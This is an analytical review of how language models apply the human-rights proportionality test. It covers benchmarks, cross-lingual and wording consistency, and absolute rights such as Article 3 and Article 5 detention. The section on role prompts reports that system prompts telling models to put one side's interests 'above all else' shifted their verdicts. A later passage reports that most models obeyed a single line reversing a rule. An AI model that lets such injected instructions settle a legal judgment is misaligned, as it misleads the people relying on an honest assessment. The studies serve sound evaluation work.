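The dissenting opinion reaches the same verdict as the model, so it is a better standard for the model's answer than the majority's reasoning. The dissenting judges accepted that workload was relevant and that prisons need practical rules, but they objected that neither the legislature nor the Constitutional Court had weighed the workload against the prisoners' right to receive information. GPT-5.4, by contrast, found nothing to weigh on the state's side, so its answers never really reach the balancing step. The low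 mark for this step looks deserved, though a marker should not have deducted anything for the verdict.

### A mistake in the expert prompt

The expert prompt, as printed in the appendix, mistakenly reverses the two outcomes at the last step. The model has to decide whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society, then predict a violation if it was and no violation if it was not.

GPT-5.4 did not act on this instruction in *Tergek*. It found the refusal unnecessary and predicted a violation, as the law requires. Mistral Medium 3.5, which the researchers ran on the case as an extra comparison, did the same. The overall results also suggest that GPT-5.4 did not follow the instruction. If it had, and every case had depended on the last step, its accuracy under the expert prompt would have been about 23% instead of 77%. Its predictions under that prompt differed from those under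 each of the other prompts in at most one case.

The error may exist only in the appendix, in which case the model never saw it, or the model may have seen it and applied the correct rule anyway. The released code should show which wording the model received. Until someone checks it, the experiment is not evidence that GPT-5.4 corrects faulty legal instructions. The error may also have been in the LLM judges' instructions, which included a description of the four steps that the appendix does not reprint.

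Whichever explanation is right, an answer could follow the expert prompt perfectly and still leave out balancing. Under necessity, the model has to consider whether there was a pressing social need, whether the state used the least restrictive measure possible, and whether its reasons were relevant and sufficient. The prompt contains no question about whether the benefit of the restriction justified the harm.

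The omission can't fully explain the weak necessity reasoning, because the students found the same weakness under the guide prompt. The procedure that GPT-5.4 wrote for itself from the Court's guide does mention the severity of the sanction, how much discretion the state should have and, at least where two rights conflict, a fair balance.

Requiring "the least restrictive measure possible" is also stricter than the Court's approach to general measures. Ní Chinnéide explains that in such cases the Court asks whether the state stayed within its discretion, not whether it could have adopted a milder rule, though she adds that the case law is somewhat unclear. A model that applied the prompt literally would strike down many general rules that the Court upholds.

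The prompt's lawfulness step is too narrow. It instructs the model to stop and predict a violation if the interference has no basis in domestic law, but it does not mention accessibility, foreseeability or safeguards. In *Tergek*, GPT-5.4 found a formal basis in domestic law, so the instruction to stop did not strictly apply. It then criticised the quality of that law, going beyond the prompt by considering foreseeability. Continuing to the later steps therefore looks less like a mistake than it would if the prompt had stated the full legality test. The answer's conclusion on lawfulness was still too vague.

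### Other rights and other courts

Apart from an experiment on freedom of assembly, no published test appears to grade a model step by step on a human rights restriction. None was found for privacy under Article 8, liberty under Article 5 or the Canadian *Oakes* test. Raina and colleagues plan to extend their own work to Articles 3 and 11.

Neither of two recent Canadian benchmarks requires a model to apply the *Oakes* test. In *GRACE* (2026), a model has to answer questions from the text of a single statute and may not use case law, which rules out *Oakes* because the test comes from a Supreme Court judgment. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), the model receives passages from past Canadian decisions and summarises what courts have decided on similar issues, under the headings "Opening Statements", "Supporting Arguments" and "Final Conclusion". The model could report that a court applied *Oakes*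 without applying any part of the test itself.

German law exams come closer to testing each step, because proportionality is a standard topic in public law and students must work through each requirement in turn. *BenGER* (2026) covers 596 exam-style cases in civil, criminal and public law. Zubaer and colleagues report that an LLM judge scores each solution on ten weighted dimensions, and that its marks correlated at 0.76 with human examiners' marks, a much stronger agreement than the judges achieved in the Article 10 experiment.

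Zubaer and colleagues' own benchmark consists of 81 public-law cases from an exam preparation course at the University of Passau. The model has to write a complete legal opinion, and the reference solutions average 7,080 words. Three LLM judges each give the whole essay a single mark, and the median is the final score. To check the scale, the researchers also submitted the reference solutions, which scored 100, and solutions to the wrong case, which scored 0. They kept the cases private and found no sign that any model had memorised the solutions.

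| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43.8 |
| Median of the 32 models | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 |

The gap between the second and third models is larger than the gap between the third and the eighteenth. A smaller or cheaper model may therefore not cover the steps as reliably as GPT-5.4 did, and the strongest models now available may not share GPT-5.4's weaknesses. GPT-5.4 was not among the 32 models.

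Models also left out much more in these essays than in the Article 10 answers. On average, a model cited 14.5 legal provisions, compared with 52 in the reference solution. More than half of the provisions it cited were also in the reference solution, so the main problem was that it left out much of the relevant law. An exam essay requires far more than a 1,000-word answer about one article, and the model isn't told which right is at stake. It must first find the issues, as a lawyer would with a new client, and then analyse them step by step.

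A single mark for the whole essay cannot show where the proportionality analysis went wrong. An essay that scores 76 might handle admissibility well but merge necessity with balancing, or it might handle admissibility badly and keep the two steps separate. The reference solutions already exist, so a researcher could take the cases about restrictions of fundamental rights and have examiners mark suitability, necessity and balancing separately.

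## Whether a model's verdict shifts with language, wording or assigned role

If the facts and the law stay the same, a model should reach the same verdict on the station leaflet ban in Hindi as in English. Nor should the verdict change if the model is asked for a number instead of a paragraph, is given the tenants' argument before the council's, or is told that it works for one side.

Some changes that look irrelevant do alter the question, though:

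| Change to the question about the leaflet ban | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|
| A competent translator puts the facts and the by-law into Hindi, and the question still names Article 10 | No |
| Someone asks in Hindi and names no legal system | Possibly, since the model may reasonably assume that Indian law applies |
| The tenants' argument comes first | No |
| "You advise the council. Is the ban lawful?" | No, though the practical advice may differ |
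| "Argue that the ban is lawful" | Yes, because the model is now an advocate and its conclusion is no longer a verdict |

In cases like the second row, some medical researchers treat any difference between languages as an error, while others think an answer should fit the linguistic and cultural context, according to *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026). In law, naming the treaty that applies makes it much easier to decide whether a difference is an error.

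### Why a stable model can still be wrong

Suppose a researcher gives a model two equivalent versions of every case, and the verdict differs between them in a share *f* of the cases. In each of those cases, only one of the two verdicts can match the court's, so:

average outcome accuracy ≤ 1 − *f*/2

A model that changes its verdict in 20% of cases therefore cannot score above 90%. But consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model may never change its verdict and still be wrong every time. For this reason, *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) tests whether a method makes answers more consistent after accounting for any gain in accuracy.

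Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same verdict when a question is repeated word for word. They put 500 US federal appeals, each with one dissenting judge, to three models 20 times. They set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the answers. Claude 3.5 gave more than one verdict on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These figures include questions where only one of the 20 answers differed, so two runs chosen at random would disagree less often.

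All three models gave contradictory answers on a commercial speech case in which the restriction could be no more extensive than necessary to serve the state's interest, a requirement close to the necessity stage of the proportionality test. The models found this requirement met when they upheld the restriction and unmet when they ruled the other way. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments or interests, so a lawyer who read just one could not have known that the same model also reached the opposite result.

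Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable of the three models, all of which are now old, but it agreed with the courts only 53% of the time. Judges had disagreed about every case, so very high agreement was unlikely. Even so, the model's stability did not show that it could predict the results.

### Eleven models and 1,152 scenarios

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested how models react to restrictions on human rights in eight languages. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in English, each with a government restricting one of the 24 rights in Articles 4 to 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each right has six scenarios: a mild and a severe restriction, each in normal times, during civil unrest and after a natural disaster. They then used Google Translate to translate the scenarios into Arabic,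 Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu, for a total of 1,152 across all eight languages.

The researchers asked eleven models whether the government's action was acceptable. In one format, the model picked a number from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). In the other, it wrote a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale, after translation into English if necessary. The endorsement score is the average rating.

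To check the grading, two graduate students rated 100 of the paragraphs. They gave the same rating 56% of the time and were within one point of each other 95% of the time. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one student on 80% of the paragraphs and as the other on 62%, so it matched each student more often than they matched each other.

**Language.** Endorsement of the restrictions was lowest in English and Spanish, and most models endorsed them considerably more in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score varied most, from 2.82 in Spanish (just below neutral) to 4.6 in Hindi (near the top of the scale). Models differed most from one another in Zulu, where scores ranged from 1.74 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

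Samway and colleagues also wrote scenarios about 14 articles of the European Convention and used them in four languages:

| Model | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.45 | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Average of all eleven | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

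All eleven models scored higher in Chinese than in English, by an average of 0.54. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average gap is about 0.45.

Translation errors may explain part of the difference. In one sample scenario, a hurricane leaves much of a country "without power", and the government then monitors people in emergency shelters. The Chinese version translates "power" with a word for political power or authority, so the country seems to have lost its government instead of its electricity. In the Romanian version, the monitoring causes crime instead of deterring it, which would count against the measure at the suitability stage.

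The researchers checked the translations by translating them back into English and comparing the results with the originals. This check could easily miss the Chinese error, because the wrong word also translates back as "power".

The language a model reasons in may matter more than the language of the question. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) varied the two separately in English and Chinese moral problems and found that changing the reasoning language shifted verdicts about twice as much as changing the question's language. Samway and colleagues did not vary the two languages separately.

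When a legal question has a definite answer, a model's accuracy can depend far more on which law the question concerns than on the language it is asked in. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on EU and Saudi data protection law in English and Arabic. Accuracy was 89% to 93% on the EU law and 29% to 46% on the Saudi law, while switching languages made a small difference with no consistent direction. A model could therefore give the same wrong answer about an obscure limitation clause in every language.

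Four computer science students rated 20 of the English scenarios to provide a human comparison for the models. Their average rating was 2.86, but they gave the same rating in only 21% of comparisons, and their individual averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.60.

None of the eleven models differed significantly from the students when choosing a number, but nine did when writing paragraphs, and eight of those nine accepted the restriction more readily than the students. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can look well calibrated in one format and diverge from people in another. But the average gap between models and students was almost the same in both formats, at 0.22 and 0.29 points. The researchers sampled five paragraphs per scenario but, judging by the published figures, seem to have used only one number per scenario. If so, a gap of the same size would more easily count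 as significant in the paragraphs.

Results for individual models are better evidence that format matters. On the same 20 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.74 points less accepting when it wrote a paragraph than when it chose a number, while Llama 4 Maverick was 0.61 points more accepting.

In a further experiment, the models received a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's question, assigning them the role of "staunch defender" of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average gap between scores under the two roles was 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no role and nearly 5 as a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 in that role, but the role moved its scores more in Romanian and Chinese.

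These prompts do more than assign a job. Each tells the model to put its side's interests "above all else", which settles the balancing question before the model has read the case. A model that obeys behaves like the advocate in the last row of the leaflet table. A better test of whether a role distorts a verdict would be to tell the model that it advises a ministry and ask for an honest assessment. The result from these prompts still matters, because the company or public body that deploys a model usually writes the system prompt, and the person asking the question may never see it.

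Every model accepted restrictions on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than restrictions on civil and political rights. However, two of the three rights that models were most willing to restrict, property and freedom of movement, belong to the civil and political group; the third was education. The rights that models protected most included the presumption of innocence and equal recognition before the law.

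This ranking may partly reflect the law, because states have many lawful reasons to take property or close a road and very few to presume that somebody is guilty. The scenarios may also have differed in severity. Of the 72 scenarios labelled mild, GPT-4.1 classed only 29 as mild, 40 as moderate and three as severe.

Declaring an emergency raised endorsement of severe restrictions, and a natural disaster raised it more than civil unrest did.

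All eleven models came out before June 2025. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2, Qwen 2.5 and the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that produced the most dramatic language result date from 2024. The exact scores are therefore weak evidence about current models.

### What "acceptable" leaves out

Samway and colleagues asked whether an action was acceptable, which is a different question from whether it passes the proportionality test. The Declaration has its own limitation clause, Article 29(2), and the shelter scenario shows how much a model would need to know to apply it:

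| Requirement in Article 29(2) | Closest step of the test | What the shelter scenario provides |
|---|---|---|
| The limitation must be "determined by law" | Legality | An emergency policy, with no mention of a statute, published rules or safeguards |
| Its only purpose must be to secure other people's rights or meet the "just requirements" of morality, public order and the general welfare | Legitimate aim | Health, fair distribution of aid, and preventing crime and disorder |
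| The requirements must be those of "a democratic society" | Necessity and balancing, if a court reads the phrase as Strasbourg judges read similar words | Cameras, electronic wristbands and searches of phones, but no milder measure and no end date |

Unlike Article 10 of the European Convention, Article 29(2) does not contain the word "necessary". The Declaration is not a treaty and no court hears complaints under it, so there are no judgments to compare the models' answers with. The researchers left Articles 28 to 30 out of their scenarios and did not mention Article 29(2) or the Declaration in their question to the models.

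A careful lawyer would say that the shelter scenario lacks the facts needed for a verdict. The five-point scale has no category for that, and it can separate answers that make the same legal point. Here are two invented ones:

> The monitoring is acceptable, provided that a law limits how long it lasts.

> The monitoring is unacceptable, unless a law limits how long it lasts.

The first scores 4 and the second scores 2, although both make the measure depend on the same condition. This difference is almost four times the average gap between English and Chinese. A shift in endorsement may therefore reflect a change in tone, in how strongly the model favors the government, or in its legal analysis.

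Models endorsed milder restrictions more readily, and Samway and colleagues suggest that they were responding to proportionality. Responding to a measure's severity is at most part of the balancing stage, and a model can do it without considering whether a less restrictive measure would work as well.

### Order, phrasing and irrelevant facts

Studies of ordinary court cases come closer to measuring changes in a legal verdict. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges disagreed. They gave 20 model set-ups the facts and one argument for each side, then reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The verdict changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.

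Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order matters beyond the ordinary variation between runs. They compare these figures with how often each model gave its most common verdict when it received no arguments. But if a model gives its usual verdict 89% of the time, the chance that two runs differ can be as high as 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%. The last column applies this correction, assuming that arguments do not themselves make a model more or less variable:

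| Model set-up | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Highest rate that ordinary variation would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 14% | 20% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning effort | 17% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 6% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning effort | 58% | 40% |

The order of the arguments clearly seems to affect the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-nano. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort, chance could explain all the changes in verdict.

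A model's verdict also should not depend on whether it can see its earlier one. In another trial, Suttle and Lillis gave each model an argument for the side it had previously rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger thinking budget changed its verdict 11% of the time when it saw only the facts and the argument, but 55% of the time when the prompt also included its earlier answer. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort changed its verdict less often when it saw its earlier answer, 6% of the time instead of 19%. When a lawyer replies to a chatbot's answer with an objection, the model sees its earlier answer, so it may be safer to put the objection in a new conversation with some models and in the same one with others.

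Small changes in wording can also change a model's verdict, at least for older models. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes in nine wordings, with some changes as small as replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes". The models' conclusions could differ greatly between wordings, and the researchers warn that a party with a stake in the result could exploit this.

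Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, found that models often did better on multiple-choice legal questions when they saw only the answer options than when "none of the provided options is correct" replaced the right answer. A model could therefore do well on a multiple-choice test of proportionality by recognising what correct options tend to look like.

In *LLMs on Trial* (2025), Hu, Xue and colleagues changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time in Chinese criminal cases, such as the defendant's ethnicity or whether the court broadcast the trial. They distinguish inconsistency, where the predicted sentence changes, from bias, where it changes in a particular direction. Both were widespread among the 16 models. The models that predicted real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, perhaps because real sentences contain some of the same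 biases, in which case their higher accuracy could partly result from unfairness.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant emotional stories barely changed models' decisions when the models had a clear rule to apply, although seven of the eight models readily complied with a single line that reversed the rule. A proportionality case leaves more room for sympathy than a fixed rule does, so the finding about emotional stories may not apply to balancing.

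Newer models seem more consistent, though the evidence comes mostly from outside law. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on 97.9% of questions about Swiss popular votes, while a Mistral model did so on 50.0%. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by Meta researchers, used nine recent models to grade texts for qualities such as toxicity. On average, each model changed 2% to 9% of its verdicts when the researchers repeated the question, added a meaningless string of characters or swapped the order of two arguments.

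No published study appears to have given a model the same rights case in several languages, kept the applicable law fixed, and graded each step of its answer. In the closest evidence on wording, Raina and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's predictions about Article 10 hardly changed across three prompts. But the model tends to predict a violation, which would keep its verdicts stable even if it applied the test incorrectly.

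## Rights and legal systems where the test does not apply or applies differently

Before a model asks whether a measure is proportionate, it has to work out which right the measure affects and whether the state may restrict that right at all. Here is an invented answer about a police officer who threatens to hurt a kidnapper unless he reveals where a child is:

> The threat had a basis in police law and pursued the legitimate aim of saving a life. It was likely to make him talk, gentler questioning had failed, and ten minutes of fear weigh less than a child's death. The threat was therefore proportionate.

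The answer is wrong from the first line because freedom from ill-treatment is an absolute right, so the four-stage test does not apply to it. The answer would still get full marks for step occurrence, because it covers legality and all four stages in the right order.

### Ill-treatment and public danger

The European Court of Human Rights decided a case on almost these facts. Strasbourg Observers' *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), a commentary on the judgment, recounts that Magnus Gäfgen lured a child into his flat, suffocated him, hid the body and demanded a ransom from the parents. The deputy chief of the Frankfurt police thought the boy might still be alive. He had an officer threaten Gäfgen that a specially trained colleague would arrive by helicopter and inflict intolerable pain on him. The interrogation under threat lasted about ten minutes, and Gäfgen revealed where the body was.

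The judges accepted that the police were trying to save a child's life, but held that the threat was inhuman treatment under Article 3, which allows no "justifying factors or balancing of interests". In a retrospective, Strasbourg Observers (2020) quotes the judgment's rule that "there can be no weighing of other interests against article 3". Article 15 of the Convention lets states suspend some rights when the life of the nation is threatened, but they cannot suspend Article 3.

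*Saadi v. Italy* (2008) concerned ill-treatment that had not happened yet and for which another state would have been responsible. Italy wanted to deport Nassim Saadi to Tunisia under a decree against international terrorism. A Tunisian military court had sentenced him in his absence to twenty years in prison, and Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department had reported that Tunisia tortured terrorism suspects.

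The British government joined Saadi v Italy to argue for two changes to the law. It wanted the judges to weigh the risk to Saadi against the danger he posed to others, because Italy itself would not be inflicting the ill-treatment. It also wanted a dangerous person to have to prove that ill-treatment was "more likely than not", instead of showing substantial grounds for believing that there was a real risk, as the existing standard required.

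The judges rejected both proposals. Whether Saadi was dangerous in Italy and whether he would be tortured in Tunisia are separate questions of fact, so the danger he posed did not reduce his risk of torture. The judges also saw that the stricter standard of proof would have introduced the same balancing indirectly, by making it easier for the state to expose a dangerous person to the same risk.

A language model could make that second mistake while seeming to respect the rule. It might state that Article 3 is absolute and then write (again, an invented sentence) "given the threat he poses, only very strong evidence of a risk could prevent his removal". Someone marking the answer has to check what role the danger plays in the reasoning.

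Saadi also complained that deportation would separate him from his partner and their son, which falls under Article 8. Italy replied with a conventional proportionality argument about legal basis, security and the burden on the family. The judges did not need to decide this complaint because they had already found that deportation would breach Article 3. If there had been no risk of torture, his dangerousness, which is irrelevant under Article 3, could have been central to the Article 8 complaint because the judges would have had to weigh it against his family life.

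### How severe the treatment is

Article 3 applies only to treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. Judges assess severity by looking at how long the treatment lasted, its physical and mental effects and, in some cases, the victim's sex, age and health. They can also consider why the officials acted and in what setting. In *Gäfgen*, the judges considered the handcuffs, the planning behind the threat and the fear it caused, and concluded that the threat was inhuman treatment but not severe enough to be torture.

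This can look like balancing because the judges consider several factors and reach an overall view. But they are classifying the treatment, and none of the factors is the benefit that other people get from it. Two invented sentences show the difference:

> Ten minutes of threats with no physical injury is too mild to fall under Article 3.

> Ten minutes of threats is a small price for a child's life, so it is too mild to fall under Article 3.

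The judges in *Gäfgen* disagreed with the conclusion in both sentences. The first sentence gives a poor answer to the question about severity, while the second answers a question that Article 3 does not permit. A marker who records only "found no violation" would treat them as the same error.

Applying the threshold involves some judgement about what a state may do. Suffering counts as inhuman or degrading only if it goes beyond what lawful punishment inevitably involves, so a judge needs some idea of ordinary imprisonment to decide that a particular prison is worse. The rule against weighing is strict only once the treatment is above the threshold.

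A model can also infer too much from the fact that a right is absolute. The German courts excluded the statements that Gäfgen made before his trial but admitted other evidence that the police had found because of the threat. Strasbourg Observers reports that the European Court held that admitting this evidence did not violate the Convention. A model that concludes the trial was unfair because Article 3 is absolute makes an error, since the fairness of a trial must be assessed under Article 6.

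Ast notes in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights* that people in Germany and elsewhere disagree about whether the prohibition of torture allows exemptions. A model asked whether torture could ever be morally right can therefore reasonably set out both sides. If asked whether torture violates Article 3, however, it should not present the question as open, because the Grand Chamber has answered it.

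### Holding a belief and manifesting it

Article 9 of the Convention contains an absolute right and a qualified one. Its first paragraph protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but the limitation clause in the second paragraph covers only the freedom to "manifest" a religion or belief, for instance by worshipping, teaching or wearing religious dress. The state therefore cannot use the clause to justify controlling what somebody believes.

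A ministry that orders its staff to sign a statement renouncing their faith violates Article 9, however much the order would reassure the public that the ministry is neutral. If the ministry instead tells staff to take down religious posters at the public counter, it is restricting a manifestation of belief, and the usual questions about law, aim, necessity and balance apply.

Lists of qualified rights usually name Article 9 as a whole, which hides this difference, so a model that has learned "Article 9 is qualified" could apply the test to both orders. The same difference exists for opinions under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, where everyone may hold opinions without interference and only their expression can be restricted.

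### Detention and the Convention's closed list

The right to liberty is harder to classify because proportionality is relevant to some kinds of detention and not to others. The judge first decides which, if any, of the six grounds in Article 5's closed list, (a) to (f), covers the detention.

Samway and colleagues studied how readily models accept restrictions on rights. In one of their scenarios, for example, a government lets security forces hold people for extended periods without charge or a lawyer, on the basis of secret intelligence, to prevent attacks on infrastructure. A model could write at length about the threat, milder options such as surveillance, and the harm to innocent people. A lawyer applying the Convention would instead ask which of its six grounds for detention covers holding someone without any intention of charging them, and would probably find none.

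In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights rejected the British government's argument that Article 5 of the European Convention allowed a balance between terrorism suspects' liberty and the public's safety. The government had detained foreign suspects whom it could not deport because they might be tortured.

However, states can suspend Article 5 in an emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Britain had tried to do this, so the judges did consider proportionality. They found the policy disproportionate because it applied to foreign suspects but not British ones. Samway and colleagues' scenario involves no state of emergency, so this exception does not apply.

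Detention that fits one of the six grounds must also be lawful under national law and not arbitrary. The European Court of Human Rights explained what "arbitrary" means for the different grounds in *Saadi v. the United Kingdom* (2008), which involved a different applicant from *Saadi v. Italy*.

| Ground in Article 5(1) | Does the state have to show that detention was necessary? |
|---|---|
| (a) Sentence after conviction | No. The detention must follow from a lawful conviction, and its length is normally for national courts |
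| (b) Disobeying a court order, or securing a legal obligation | Yes. For a legal obligation, judges also weigh the importance of fulfilling it immediately against liberty |
| (c) Suspicion of an offence, or preventing an offence or escape | For prevention, the clause itself says "reasonably considered necessary" |
| (d) Educational supervision of minors, or bringing them before an authority | Yes |
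| (e) Infectious disease, mental disorder, alcohol, drugs, vagrancy | Yes. Detention is a last resort |
| (f) Preventing unauthorised entry, or deportation | No, but good faith, a close link to the purpose, suitable conditions and a reasonable length are required |

*Witold Litwa v. Poland* (2000) shows how the necessity question works under ground (e), which permits the detention of "alcoholics". The Polish police took Litwa, who was almost blind, to a sobering-up centre in Kraków after a disturbance. The judges held that ground (e) could cover someone who is merely drunk if his behaviour endangers himself or others, but they doubted that Litwa had endangered anyone. Polish law also gave the police less drastic options, such as taking a drunk person home, which nobody seemed to have considered. The judges found a violation by six votes to one, according to the legal research service Lexploria.

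The reasoning in *Litwa* resembles the necessity stage, but the judges first had to decide whether the detention fell under ground (e). If the police had detained a sober man for being rude to them, evidence that milder measures had failed would not have brought the detention under that ground.

In *Saadi v. the United Kingdom*, immigration officers detained the asylum seeker Shayan Baram Saadi for seven days at the Oakington centre after he had reported to them as instructed. The government wanted applicants on site because this made it easier to hold up to 150 interviews a day and quickly decide some 13,000 of the roughly 84,000 asylum applications it handled each year. It did not claim that Saadi would run away.

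Under the ordinary necessity test, the government would have had difficulty explaining why Saadi could not simply attend his interview, but the Grand Chamber did not require an explanation. The judges found that officials had acted in good faith, that a quick decision was closely connected to controlling entry, that the centre had suitable facilities and that seven days was not too long. The case summary *Saadi v. United Kingdom* gives the vote on this point as eleven to six. The dissenting opinion, which Lexploria reproduces, stresses that the majority required only good faith and a close connection with preventing unauthorised entry.

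Britain did lose on a separate point under Article 5(2), which requires the authorities to give reasons for a detention promptly. Nobody told Saadi's representative the real reason until 76 hours after the detention began.

### Detention under the Covenant

Article 9 of the Covenant has no list of permitted grounds. It forbids "arbitrary" detention, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, counts unnecessary or disproportionate detention as arbitrary. Its General Comment No. 35 (2014) says that when asylum seekers enter unlawfully, a state may hold them for a short initial period to record their claims and check who they are. To hold someone longer while it decides their claim, the state needs reasons specific to that person, such as a likelihood of absconding.

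The UN refugee agency relied on this body of law when it intervened in the European Court of Human Rights proceedings over Oakington. It argued that detention for administrative convenience failed the international test of necessity, and that a state could detain someone only if less intrusive measures were insufficient. The Court's majority did not adopt that test. Saadi might therefore have won before the Committee on the same facts, although the Committee could have treated his seven days in detention as part of the initial period.

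The answer "he could have reported daily, so his detention was unnecessary and therefore a violation" is wrong under Article 5(1)(f) of the Convention, and at least arguable under Article 9 of the Covenant. It would be right in a case like *Litwa*. Questions about detention should name both the treaty and the state's ground for detention. Otherwise the marker cannot tell whether the model got the law wrong or answered under a different treaty.

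### The United States

American constitutional law has no general proportionality test, but its courts do compare means and ends in many cases. The strictest version is called strict scrutiny. Judges apply it to laws that restrict speech because of its content, among others, and it overlaps with the four-stage test without being the same:

| Question | Four-stage test | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
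| How important must the aim be? | Legitimate, or in some countries important enough to justify limiting a right | Compelling |
| Must the measure help? | It must be capable of advancing the aim | The government must show that it addresses a real problem |
| Would a milder measure do? | A milder measure that works as well defeats the restriction | Largely the same, and the government has to prove that none would |
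| Is the benefit worth the harm? | A separate last stage | No separate stage |
| Which restrictions does it cover? | In principle, all restrictions on qualified rights | Only certain kinds |

Strict scrutiny would not apply to the ban on leaflets near the station, because the ban covers every leaflet, whatever it says. American judges use a less demanding test for such rules, which the US Supreme Court applied in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) when it struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The state had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail to achieve its aims, and it had not seriously tried such measures.

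This would change the stage at which the leaflet ban fails in version C, where the ten-metre strip leaves the exits blocked for two minutes a week longer than the ban does. A German judge would probably strike the ban down on balancing. An American judge could say that two extra minutes do not make the strip "fail", and strike the ban down for restricting too much speech. The verdict is the same, but a model that explained the American result by a final balancing stage would misstate the law.

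*United States v. Stevens* (2010) concerned a different use of balancing. Robert Stevens had sold videos of dogfights and was convicted under a federal law against selling depictions of animal cruelty. The government argued that courts should weigh the value of a type of speech against its harm to society to decide whether the Constitution protects it at all. The Supreme Court called this proposal "startling and dangerous".

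The Court reasoned that the people who adopted the First Amendment had already decided that the benefits of free speech outweighed its harms, so judges could not weigh them again for each kind of speech. Some kinds, such as fraud and incitement, have long been unprotected, but the government could not add another by showing that it does more harm than good. The Court then struck down the law by eight votes to one because it covered far too much, including ordinary hunting videos. The decision still allows strict scrutiny, which starts from a protected right and requires the government to justify restricting it.

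The Court went further for guns. New York gave people a general licence to carry a concealed handgun only if they had a special need to defend themselves. Lower courts had generally assessed such laws in two steps, first looking at the historical scope of the right and then comparing the law's means with its ends. In *New York State Rifle and Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court called this "one step too many" and removed the comparison. If the text of the Second Amendment covers what someone wants to do, the government has to show that its restriction fits the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms. The Court ruled by six votes to three that New York had not shown this.

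A model whose training data contains many older judgments could easily write this invented answer about a gun law: "The state has a compelling interest in preventing shootings, and no narrower rule would prevent as many, so the law is constitutional." The answer applies strict scrutiny competently, but strict scrutiny has been the wrong test for gun laws since *Bruen*.

A law can survive the historical test. In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), the Court upheld a ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders because early American laws had also disarmed or restrained people who threatened others. A modern law must fit the principles behind the old ones but need not match any of them exactly. Judges compare why and how the old and new laws burden the right, but they do not ask whether the new law's benefits exceed its harm.

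American courts do balance interests in some cases, and a model would be just as wrong to say that they never do. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), for example, they weigh the individual's interest, the risk of error and the government's interest when deciding what kind of hearing someone must get before losing a benefit.

### What the results on torture and slavery show

The closest published results on absolute rights come from Samway and colleagues, whose scenarios include six about torture and six about slavery. Freedom from torture was one of the three rights whose restriction the models accepted least, according to each right's endorsement score. The researchers do not mention freedom from slavery among the most or least protected rights. The pattern across rights partly carried over to their scenarios based on the European Convention, with a correlation of 0.66 over 14 pairs of articles.

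The low score for torture is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the models applied the ban on weighing. A model could reject torture by weighing the harm against the benefit and finding the harm greater, and that model might accept torture if the benefit were larger.

A score of 1 means that the model clearly condemns an action, and a 2 means that it disapproves but concedes that the action could work in limited cases. A 2 may be sensible for a ban on leaflets, but only a 1 is consistent with Article 3 for torture. A model that gives equal numbers of 1s and 2s on torture would average 1.5, which looks like firm rejection, although half its answers leave room for exceptions. The share of answers that score exactly 1 would be more informative than the average.

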